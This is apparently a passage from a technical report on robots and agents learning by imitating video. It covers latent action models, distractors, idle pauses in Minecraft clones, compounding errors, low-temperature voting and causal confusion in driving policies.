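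The same thing happens in a simplified mathematical version of these methods. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves that training a linear latent action model is equivalent to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The proof assumes that changes between frames are uncorrelated with the current frame. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) studies video in which outside motion is comparable to or larger than the agent's, which it describes as typical of in-the-wild video, and shows that the loss makes information about this motion leak into the code. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) is more hopeful, proving that LAPO with an extra term for the entropy of the codes can recover suitable actions, but only under certain conditions.

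With two bits, the code could describe both the arm and the curtain, and the loss would fall to zero. But the policy would then have to predict the curtain as well, and might learn to use it as a cue for moving the arm.

### Measuring the damage from distractors

A *distractor* is movement or detail in a video that the demonstrator's actions don't cause. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested how much distractors harm latent action methods in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They used four simulated tasks: running as a cheetah, running as a two-legged walker, hopping on one leg and walking as a humanoid. For each task they collected 5,000 recordings of a skilled agent. As distractors, they played videos from a set of 60 behind the body, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. They chose the hardest setting at which behavioural cloning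 with all the true actions could still match the skilled agent, so that any shortfall would come from the latent action codes.

Nikulin and colleagues evaluated the codes by using a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict the true action from the code. They also measured the final policy's performance on a scale where 1 is the score of a policy cloned from all the true actions.

LAPO did worse than a policy cloned directly from the few labelled recordings that LAPO used for its decoder. The narrow code may have been part of the problem. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that such a bottleneck can lead the inverse model to encode noise when noise explains the changes more easily than actions do, as with the curtain in the example above.

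Their modified method, LAOM, drops the rounding and widens the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. It infers codes from frames up to ten steps apart and predicts a compressed summary of the later frame instead of its pixels. It also shifts and rotates the images at random during training. These changes made the codes eight times better according to the probe, but improved the final policy at most twofold. The probe only detects whether the true action is somewhere in the code, whereas the policy also has to predict everything else in the code, including the background video.

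Labels produced the larger gain. Latent action methods already need some labelled recordings for the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels while learning the codes, requiring the codes to predict the true action wherever it was known. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised the final policy's score roughly fourfold, to 0.44. In the curtain example, a few frames labelled "up" or "down" would be enough to penalise a code that described only the curtain.

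These figures are probably optimistic for web video, because Nikulin and colleagues had the true actions for the entire dataset and used them to tune their methods. When they trained on three of the bodies and tested on the fourth, even the version with labels did no better than cloning from the labelled recordings alone. But that version handled unfamiliar background videos better than an ordinary inverse dynamics model. This matters for projects like OpenAI's, since a small set of labelled recordings may not include the distractors in the rest of the footage.

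### More video may not help

Collecting more footage won't necessarily solve the problem. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, studied video that contains *exogenous noise*, meaning things that change over time in their own way whatever the agent does, such as geese walking about in the background. (Nikulin and colleagues describe this noise as correlated with the agent's actions, but in Misra and colleagues' definition it evolves independently of them.)

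Their example is a picture of N × N identical mazes with an agent in each. The learner will control one of these agents, but the video does not show which. To be sure of being useful, a summary of the picture must therefore track every maze. If each agent can be in 10 positions, one maze has 10 possible states, but a 3 × 3 grid of mazes has 10⁹. With a record of the actions, the learner could find its maze by checking which agent's movements matched them.

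The general result concerns a learner that uses video to sort observations into a limited number of states, fixes that sorting, and then learns a task by reinforcement learning. For any shortfall ε between 0 and 1, suppose the learner distinguishes at most

$$2^{\,1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$$

states. Then there is an environment in which its policy falls more than ε short of the best achievable reward, regardless of how much video it had or how long it practises. For ε = 0.01, the limit is about 17 million states. The environments in the proof are not hard in themselves, since an algorithm that learns by acting in them needs only a moderate amount of experience.

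This is a worst case, and Misra and colleagues think latent actions should do well where the agent's own actions explain most of the change, as in 3D games. When a Minecraft player turns her head, her action changes nearly every pixel. In video from a fixed kitchen camera, a person's movements change much less of the image.

Misra and colleagues also drew ten coloured diamonds over the picture of a small navigation game. When the diamonds jumped to random places in every frame, they hardly affected a method that learned by predicting future frames. When they drifted along predictable paths, that method's performance fell sharply, and a method that learned to judge whether one frame could follow another failed completely. This second method could succeed in training by tracking the diamonds and ignoring the player. A method with access to the recorded actions still worked well. People walking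 past and traffic outside a window move more like the drifting diamonds than the jumping ones.

### Pointing out the demonstrator

If the video can't show which changes the demonstrator caused, that information has to come from another source, which need not be action labels. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from a segmentation model, which outlines an object throughout a video after someone draws a box around it in the first frame. Its method, MaskLAM, keeps LAPO's two networks but counts prediction errors only on the agent's pixels. In the curtain example, this removes the 200 curtain pixels from the loss, so the bit has only the arm to describe.

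With distractors present, MaskLAM cut the probe's error by a factor of up to 3.51 compared with LAPO and raised the final policy's return by a factor of up to 4.97. Small errors in the outlines did little harm. Fechner and colleagues conclude that MaskLAM closes the gap to LAOM with labels, but their results support this on only one of the two benchmarks. On simulated robot-arm tasks, MaskLAM succeeded at about 83% of the skilled agent's rate, compared with 78% for LAOM. On the moving-body tasks that Nikulin and colleagues had used, MaskLAM reached 36% to 38% of the skilled agent's return, compared with 57% for LAOM. Both benchmarks used only synthetic distractors.

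An earlier approach divides the scene into objects automatically. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) use a small number of action labels to keep only the objects that best predict the actions. They report recovering about half of the performance that LAPO lost to distractors. When Fechner and colleagues tested this method with different distractor settings, it did much better than LAPO on the robot-arm tasks but worse on the moving bodies.

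Outlining the agent also affects what the robot copies. If a developer outlines the tea-maker's hands, the loss excludes the kettle, the water and the cup. The networks still receive the whole picture, but training doesn't penalise them for failing to predict whether the water lands in the cup. Fechner and colleagues outline only the agent because listing every object it might touch would be impractical. For the tea clip, this choice would favour copying the person's movements over their results.

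### Training the code for the robot that will use it

LAPO fixes its codes before it trains the policy and decoder, so a code can be good for predicting frames but hard for a policy to predict, or hard to convert into precise movements. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) trains all the parts side by side on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled demonstrations. Summing the losses failed because it pulled the codes towards whatever was easiest for the policy to predict, even where this made them less useful for control. ELA instead alternates between updating the codes and updating the policy, and ties both to features from a separate vision network whose weights stay fixed.

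On ten simulated tabletop tasks, each with 50 demonstrations but action labels for only five, ELA raised the success rate of a standard imitation method from 31% to 54%. It raised that of another method, which also learns to predict video, from 19% to 59%. Hsu and Stone then trained a real robot arm on five kitchen tasks, using ten labelled robot demonstrations and 40 videos of people per task. The arm succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 48% for the standard method using the robot demonstrations alone. Three existing latent action models trained on more than a million recordings succeeded in 8% to 27% of trials.

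The human videos didn't help the robot open an oven door, which requires precise control along a fixed arc. The robot succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts with ELA and 7 of 20 without it. Hsu and Stone haven't yet tested the method at large scale, and they matched the human videos to the robot's tasks. A developer who uses web video would also have to deal with clips of people doing other tasks.

### Finding the actions by practice

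A learner that can act can also record its own actions and learn from them. Baker and colleagues saw that the difficulty is reaching situations worth learning from. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Mirror. One network, the *video planner*, generates video of how a task might continue from the current frame. A second network, initially untrained, predicts the action that would produce the next planned frame. The agent adds random noise to the predicted action and executes it. The second network then trains on the executed action and the frame that followed, so even a failed attempt provides a correct label. As its predictions improve, the agent follows the plan further and reaches new situations.

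Mirror learned to play Minecraft without action labels or rewards. After five hours of play per task, it found a cave in 82% of attempts and built and photographed a waterfall in 36%, compared with 95% and 100% for people. Using a labelling network trained on human key presses raised Mirror's success rates only to 91% and 45%. It never built an animal pen or a village house, with or without the labels. In a longer test, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games after about 140 hours of practice, but it needed hand-written rules to choose each subgoal.

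Mirror still depends heavily on human footage. Its planner trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video from OpenAI's project, and if people in the footage do something visibly pointless, the planner may well include it in the plan. Video doesn't pass on habits that have no visible effect. In two Atari games, Ryu and colleagues replaced the planner with frames from a skilled agent that often pressed the fire button when it couldn't shoot. Those presses didn't change the picture, so the frames gave Mirror no reason to copy them, and it scored 10% and 25% higher than the skilled agent. For the same reason, Mirror can't infer an action that matters but leaves no visible trace, such as a firmer grip on the kettle.

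Practice can also cause harm outside a game. When Mirror reaches a step it can't perform, it relies on random noise to eventually produce the right action. In Minecraft, a wrong guess can at worst kill the character, which the game then restores. A robot learning to pour this way would miss the cup many times, so its developers would want to start with cold water to avoid burns.

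## How copying reproduces habits, pauses and mistakes

Even if every video frame were labeled with the action the demonstrator actually took, a cloned policy could still behave badly. An ideal clone takes each action as often as the demonstrators did in the same situation, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the action was wise. If one in ten demonstrators making tea lets the kettle boil dry, the ideal clone will do the same one time in ten.

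Real clones depart from this ideal, since some make mistakes that none of the demonstrators made and others outperform all of the demonstrators.

### Minecraft players who stand still

In OpenAI's Minecraft project, 35% of the players' actions involved no key press and no mouse movement. Players wait for something in the game to finish, pause between actions or fetch a glass of water. An ideal clone would therefore be idle about 35% of the time, but Baker and colleagues' early clones were idle far more, often over 95% of the time.

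They dealt with the problem by deleting idle frames from the training data. They tried deleting every idle frame, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. This generally made the clones craft items more often, and deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the alternatives.

Baker and colleagues don't explain why the clones were so idle, but an invented example shows how small an error could do it. Suppose that a player who is pausing carries on pausing at the next frame with probability 0.98, and that a player who is active starts a pause with probability 0.0108. The share of time spent idle is then

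$$\frac{0.0108}{0.0108 + (1 - 0.98)} \approx 0.35$$

If a clone learns 0.999 instead of 0.98, its share is

$$\frac{0.0108}{0.0108 + (1 - 0.999)} \approx 0.915$$

The average pause has grown from 50 frames to 1,000, or from 2.5 seconds to 50 at the game's 20 frames per second. Yet the error adds only about 0.04 to the average loss on an idle frame, less than a policy incurs by giving the right action a probability of 0.9. The increase is small because the loss is calculated one frame at a time on the players' own footage, where the player ends each pause, but when the clone plays the game, a pause lasts until the clone moves.

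A developer who removes the idle frames is deciding what the robot should copy. This suits chopping trees, but if the developer cut the motionless frames from the tea clip, the robot would have no example of letting the tea brew.

### Pauses before a change of direction

People who demonstrate tasks with a robot arm also pause. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which the arm moves down to a drawer handle, grips it and pulls. The demonstrators stop for several steps when they reach the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A policy that receives only the current image can't tell the first step of this pause from the last, because the image hardly changes.

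Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps. The training data then contain ten examples of waiting for every one of pulling, all with nearly the same image, so the policy waits with probability 10/11 at every step. It waits ten steps on average, as in the demonstrations, but one time in eleven it pulls immediately, perhaps before the gripper has closed, and about 6% of the time it waits for 30 steps or more. If the policy always took its most probable action instead, it would never pull.

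Most robot developers now use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one image and carries out several of them before processing a new image. A chunk that begins before the pause can include the whole pause. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The success rate was 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time, 89.2% for policies that used chunks, and 94.0% for policies that chose one action at a time from an image several steps old. An old image can show the arm still approaching the handle, so the policy can infer how far into the pause it is.

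Pauses explain only part of the improvement from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues estimated, for each task, how much better an older image predicted the demonstrators' actions than the current one. This difference correlated only weakly with how much chunking helped. Missing history also can't fully explain OpenAI's idle clones, because their network received earlier frames too. A policy with access to the past can learn to repeat its last action, which also prolongs pauses.

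### Half of one action and half of another

A clone can also combine parts of two sensible actions into one that makes no sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a moment when half of the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop the item they are holding. OpenAI's original policy chose each key separately, so the best it could do was press each of the four keys with probability 0.5, which makes all 16 combinations equally likely. Players used only two of these combinations. The other 14 include moving forward while dropping the item, and pressing nothing at all.

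OpenAI deleted every idle frame from the training data, but a network that chose each key separately still produced many idle frames. The project switched to a policy that chooses among 8,641 key combinations and separately chooses where to move the mouse. This reduced the idling, although the two versions collected and crafted items at similar rates.

Robot arms have a similar problem with continuous movements. If half the people in a dataset reach round the left of a kettle and half round the right, a policy that predicts the average movement will hit the kettle. Many developers therefore use *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise and can represent several ways of doing a task.

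### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A robot that reaches a centimetre too far to the left changes what its camera will show next. The difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learner reaches by its own actions is called *covariate shift*. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next example, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives a normal photograph afterwards.

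*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program trained to copy a human driver's steering in a video game. It predicted the driver's steering about as well on held-out recordings as on the training recordings. But when it drove, it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data from the driver fixed this. The driver had stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained few images from the edge. Once the program drifted there, it was likely to make another error.

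Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can accumulate. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step can cost at most 1, and that the clone errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings. If errors had no consequences for later steps, it would make Tε errors on average. In the worst case, however, the first error takes the clone somewhere unfamiliar and it does everything wrong from then on. An error at the first step can spoil T steps, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

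$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This grows with the square of the task's length. A clone that errs once in 10,000 steps would make 0.1 errors on average in a task of 1,000 steps if each error stood alone. In the worst case it spends about 50 steps going wrong. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second. The theorem itself uses a slightly looser bound,

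$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, π is the clone and π* is the demonstrator.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do produce quadratic growth, but they also give a tighter bound for tasks in which mistakes are easy to repair. If the demonstrator could take over after any wrong action and limit the extra cost of that action to u, the clone's total extra cost is at most uTε. But ε here is the clone's error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the demonstrator. Their method, DAgger, collects examples by asking the demonstrator what to do in those situations.

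### When longer tasks need not be harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic penalty, which many researchers had for years considered a basic weakness of cloning, can disappear if developers use the logarithmic loss instead of counting wrong predictions. The logarithmic loss is the cloning objective given at the start of this report.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and training selects from N candidate policies that are equally consistent, one of which is the demonstrator's. A candidate that disagrees with the recordings at even one step has given the demonstrated action a probability of zero. Its logarithmic loss is infinite, so training eliminates it. A candidate that would go astray in a large share of runs is therefore unlikely to survive n recordings. The survivors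 go astray in at most about log(N)/n of runs. If a run can lose at most R in total, the expected loss is about

$$\frac{R\,\log N}{n}$$

and the number of steps doesn't appear. When every step carries its own reward, R grows in proportion to T, so the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, and found that the clones did no worse relative to the demonstrator on longer tasks. But the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the result depends on the demonstrator's policy being among the candidate policies. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries its own reward, the quadratic penalty is unavoidable in general.

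A person in a video is a poor fit for these conditions. She may act on things the camera doesn't record, such as the weight of the kettle, and then no policy that receives only the images can match her exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined clones with incomplete information about the situation, on simulated tasks of 50 to 450 steps, and found that task length had a strong effect. It suggests that a mismatch between what the demonstrator and the clone can represent may matter more here than a shortage of data.

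### When a clone does worse than doing nothing

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A Minecraft clone can press exactly the key that a player pressed, but a robot's torque will always differ slightly from the demonstrator's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can lead to errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away.

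The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using only the demonstrations. In each system, the demonstrator's corrections keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrations, so a learner that imitates well will destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation of such a case, doing nothing led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every cloned policy.

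The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and have at most simple randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies did better in their simulation and that chunking helped further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the exponential growth. If the system is unstable on its own, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent that growth in the worst case. These results concern the hardest problems, though. The walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous controls, and its clones coped with longer tasks.

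Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking helps mainly because it bases actions on older images, rather than because it reduces the number of decisions. An older image was taken before the latest errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the upper limit on the growth of errors is the same whether a policy acts in chunks of k actions or chooses one action at a time using images k steps old.

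The explanation for why chunking helps is still incomplete. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into a policy's actions and found that they did not consistently shrink, whether the policy carried on with its chunk or planned again from a new image. Lazzati and colleagues found that training on chunks also helps by teaching a policy to predict each action from images of several different ages. Mixing these predictions averages out some of their individual errors. On a simulated tool-hanging task, policies succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with single actions, 51.6% with a fixed delay, 71.8% with a randomly varying delay and 75.2% with chunks.

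### When a copy beats its teachers

Averaging can also remove the demonstrators' own mistakes. A policy that copied a group of people perfectly could never beat the best of them, because its expected score in any situation would be the average of theirs. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves this and shows that a trained policy can get round the limit by favouring its most probable action. A setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly it does so. At a temperature of 1, the policy chooses actions with the frequencies it learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable action, which works like a vote among the demonstrators.

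Whether the vote helps depends on whether the demonstrators make the same mistakes. If 60% of people carry a full cup safely and the other 40% are split equally among eight ways of spilling it, the vote selects the safe way. But if 95% of people reach for the cup through the steam from the kettle and only 5% go round it, the vote selects reaching through the steam.

| Demonstrators | Policy that copies the frequencies | Policy that takes the most common action |
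|---|---|---|
| 60% choose well, 5% make each of eight mistakes | Right 60% of the time | Always right |
| 5% choose well, 95% share a bad habit | Right 5% of the time | Always wrong |

The good action can win the vote even if only 20% of people choose it, as long as each mistake is rarer than that. But when people share a habit, the vote selects it every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess by training networks to predict the next move in the text of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks were not shown the board or told the players' ratings (scores that estimate playing strength). One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks then played against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

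At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the third dataset chose less varied moves than those in the other two. This is consistent with the explanation, but three networks are too few to establish it.

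Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If other players don't make the same blunder in similar positions, the vote removes it. Zhang and colleagues stress that this removes errors and isn't evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of the experts it copied.

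### Random mistakes in long demonstrations

The theory behind this result assumes unlimited data about every situation. Long tasks make that assumption costly. If a person makes a random mistake at 5% of steps, the chance that a 100-step demonstration contains none is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about one in 170. After a mistake, the rest of the recording may show situations that a careful person would never have reached. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that the number of recordings needed to match a mistake-free version of the demonstrator can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the learner knows how often the mistakes occur and what they look like.

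A learner can avoid the exponential growth by asking the same imperfect demonstrator for advice in the situations it reaches, because it can then gather many opinions about the steps that matter. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models with tasks that included adding 31 numbers in clock arithmetic. When the demonstrator was wrong 20% of the time, models that could ask for its advice did much better than models that learned only from its recorded answers. A learner that copies from old online videos can't ask the people who uploaded them for advice.

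In chess, most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the dataset, so the networks can't take a literal vote among recorded moves. They must have generalised from similar positions. A robot would need to do the same in new kitchens, where it might be less clear which situations count as similar.

### A chess program that makes human mistakes

Another group of researchers wanted a chess program to reproduce people's errors. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of people at a chosen skill level. The paper found that weakening an ordinary chess program doesn't make it play like a weaker person, and that Maia matched human moves much more often. The researchers also trained networks to predict when people would make an error.

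Maia has picked up human habits as well as isolated errors. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia predicts the human move more than half of the time, although a player has over 30 legal moves on average. The paper compared Maia with Leela, a stronger program, to look for biases that earlier writers had documented in human players. Maia seemed to show most of the biases the paper examined. It preferred captures and checks, which people tend to notice more readily than quiet moves, and it was less likely than Leela to move on the edges of the board. People are also reluctant to move pieces backwards, but Maia did not show this bias.

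Chess players make scattered mistakes as well as shared ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a successor to Maia that covers all skill levels in one network, found that bad moves are generally harder to predict than good ones. It attributes this to bad moves being more random. Sampling moves at a lower temperature would probably remove many of the scattered mistakes, but it could strengthen the preference for captures and checks, because so many players share it.

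Maia's designers wanted it to copy human mistakes. The designers of a kitchen robot or a self-driving car would not want this, but the training objective is much the same. If nearly all the drivers in a dataset roll slowly through stop signs, a car that copies how often they stop will stop occasionally, and a car that always takes the most common action will never stop.

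## Rules that fit the demonstrations for the wrong reason

A clone can predict a careful driver's actions almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, several other things in the recording change at about the same time, and some of them may be easier for a network to detect than the pedestrian. A rule based on one of these works while the driver is at the wheel but can fail when the clone takes over.

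### The light on the dashboard

*Causal confusion* means relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

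Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including two stops of 50 frames each, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes four frames in total. A rule that looks for road hazards and misjudges 1% of frames is wrong in ten, so training would favour the light. But if a pedestrian steps out when the clone is driving, the light is off, so the clone doesn't brake and the light stays off. If something else applied the brakes, the light would come on and the clone would never release them.

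Testing the clone on recordings it hasn't trained on wouldn't reveal the problem, because the driver's foot controls the light in those recordings too.

Real driving policies have similar faults. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known ones. In the *inertia problem*, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is nearly always true from one frame to the next, but a policy that follows this rule doesn't pull away when the lights turn green. In the *copycat problem*, which Wen and colleagues studied in 2020, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action, because people hold the wheel or the pedal steady most of the time and repetition predicts their actions well.

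### When more information makes a clone worse

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained each policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with a record of the previous action added to what it received and once without. In the games, the record was a small number printed in the corner of the screen. A person would ignore it or find it mildly useful.

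The policies that received the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the demonstrator's moves in unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower when it played.

A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V produced the same pattern, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce the results. Two policies drove from an overhead view and were identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

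| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose between these policies by prediction error would pick the one that crashes almost twice as often. The table doesn't prove that the worse driver was copying its own past actions, since nobody tested what the network relied on. Guo and colleagues note that some researchers blame covariate shift instead. The two explanations overlap, because the dashboard light misleads a clone only after the clone's own actions have changed what the light means. But covariate shift alone doesn't explain why a policy drives worse when it receives more information.

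### Finding out which cues matter

If someone switched the brake light on by hand while the driver was cruising, she wouldn't brake. Switching the light on by hand is an *intervention*, a direct change to one thing that leaves everything else alone, so it shows whether that thing was a cause. Recordings contain no interventions of this kind.

de Haan and colleagues built a remedy on this idea. They first compressed each game frame into a short list of numbers, 30 of them in Pong, meant to describe separate features of the picture. Any subset of the 30 might be what the demonstrator was responding to, which makes 2³⁰ possibilities, or about a billion. They trained a single network that could act on any subset, then let it play with different subsets and recorded the scores. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the complexity of this method grows exponentially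 with the number of features. The number of subsets does, but de Haan and colleagues avoided trying them all by assuming that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of merit.

In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed number. It recovered all the performance lost because of the number in two of the three Atari games, and it needed only tens of attempts on the two control tasks. But the learner had to act and something had to score each attempt, so the information about which cues matter came from outside the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations. This helped on the control tasks but not in the Atari games. They thought this was because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's score.

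Robot arms can learn to rely on irrelevant objects that happen to be nearby. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to grasp a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other, with six other cubes on the table that had no part in the task. Performance dropped drastically when they removed those six cubes. To fix this, they adapted de Haan and colleagues' method to a modern robot policy and dropped the requirement that each number representing the scene describe a separate feature. They prove that the requirement isn't necessary in principle, but it may still help in practice. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the features together in one control task, their method did worse.

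A developer can also look for the demonstrations that taught the bad rule. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID, a method that uses *influence functions* to estimate how a trained policy would change if one demonstration counted for more or less in training. The robot attempts the task, and CUPID traces its successes and failures back to the demonstrations that contributed most to them. The developer can then discard the harmful ones. One of Agia's experiments applies the method to demonstrations that contain misleading correlations. The scoring rules in Bedi's audit used only the demonstrations, whereas CUPID also uses the robot's results, so someone must decide which attempts count as successes.

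### Using the demonstrator's gaze

People tend to look at what they are responding to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. They then trained policies with the objective

$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{gaze}}$$

where the first term is the usual cloning loss and the second grows when the network's activity is concentrated away from the places where the person looked. The number λ sets the balance between them. Because people remember what they saw a moment ago and look ahead to what they will need, the target for each frame also includes glances from shortly before and after it. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

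In the ordinary games, gaze raised scores by an average of 13.0% over plain cloning. The average gain was 27.1% when the researchers printed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. In the driving simulator, gaze raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones.

Gaze recovered part of the score lost to the printed number. In the game Q\*bert, plain cloning scored 8,646 without the number and 3,597 with it. Gaze raised the second score to 5,840, recovering about 44% of the loss. In Demon Attack, it recovered about 37%.

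The mathematical argument for the method depends on the assumption that demonstrators never look at irrelevant things, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrators sometimes do. They also say that the method isn't designed for policies that repeat their last action, because gaze shows which part of the picture matters but not which moment. The main obstacle to using the method on web video is that hardly anyone wears an eye tracker while filming an everyday task. But a developer may not need gaze data for every clip, since the method still worked reasonably well in two of the games when only 20% of the recordings included it.

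### A shortcut that more data can't remove

Guo and colleagues describe a design in which the shortcut follows from the training objective itself. A robot arrives at a factory with a large general-purpose policy whose weights stay fixed. When it is about to make a mistake, a person takes over the controls. A second, much smaller network learns from these takeovers to output a correction, which the robot adds to the large policy's action. For each moment of a takeover, the training target is

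$$\text{correction} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

where the first action is the person's and the second is what the large policy would have done. If the large policy would have moved the gripper 5 cm to the right and the person moved it 2 cm, the target is −3 cm.

It seems natural to tell the small network what the large policy intends to do. But a network that receives the intended action can cancel it by subtracting it. What remains to be learned is the person's whole action. The training error is the same either way, since

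$$\text{output} - (a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}) = (a_{\text{base}} + \text{output}) - a_{\text{human}}$$

Guo and colleagues compare training a small network to correct a large policy with training a policy to clone the person from scratch. They prove that, whatever the training data, every solution with the lowest error on one problem corresponds to a solution with the lowest error on the other. The small network therefore has to learn the entire task from the few times the person took over, in the situations where the large policy had failed.

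In a simulated test, a robot had to place a soft pad on a target. The large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a small network that received the intended action reduced the success rate to 40%, and the gripper often hovered over the target making small movements until time ran out. When the small network received only the size of the intended movement, the success rate was 95%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that no amount of data removes the shortcut. That is true of the equivalence they prove, but not necessarily of the harm the shortcut does. Cloning the person from scratch is a sound way to learn the task if there are enough recordings, so a much larger number of takeovers might well have made the bad design work. Withholding the intended action also doesn't make the shortcut strictly impossible, because the small network receives the same camera images as the large policy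 and could in principle work out what it intends. That is probably far too hard for such a small network, which may be why the fix works so well.

### The key and the two boxes

Covering the dashboard helps because the pedestrian, the real cause of the demonstrator's action, is still visible through the windscreen. But a demonstrator may also act on something the recording doesn't contain.

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and a person who knows which box it is in opens that one. In a thousand recordings, she opens the left box about half the time and the right box the other half. The first box she opens always holds the key.

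A network trained on these recordings will learn to open either box with probability one half. It will also learn that an opened box contains the key, because this was true all thousand times. When the network controls a robot, the robot will pick a box at random, and the network will predict with certainty that the key is inside and be wrong half of the time.

Bayes' rule shows where the certainty comes from. For someone watching the person,

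$$P(\text{key left} \mid \text{she opens left}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

since she opens the left box whenever the key is there and never otherwise. Her choice is evidence because she knew. The robot opens the left box half of the time wherever the key is, so

$$P(\text{key left} \mid \text{robot opens left}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

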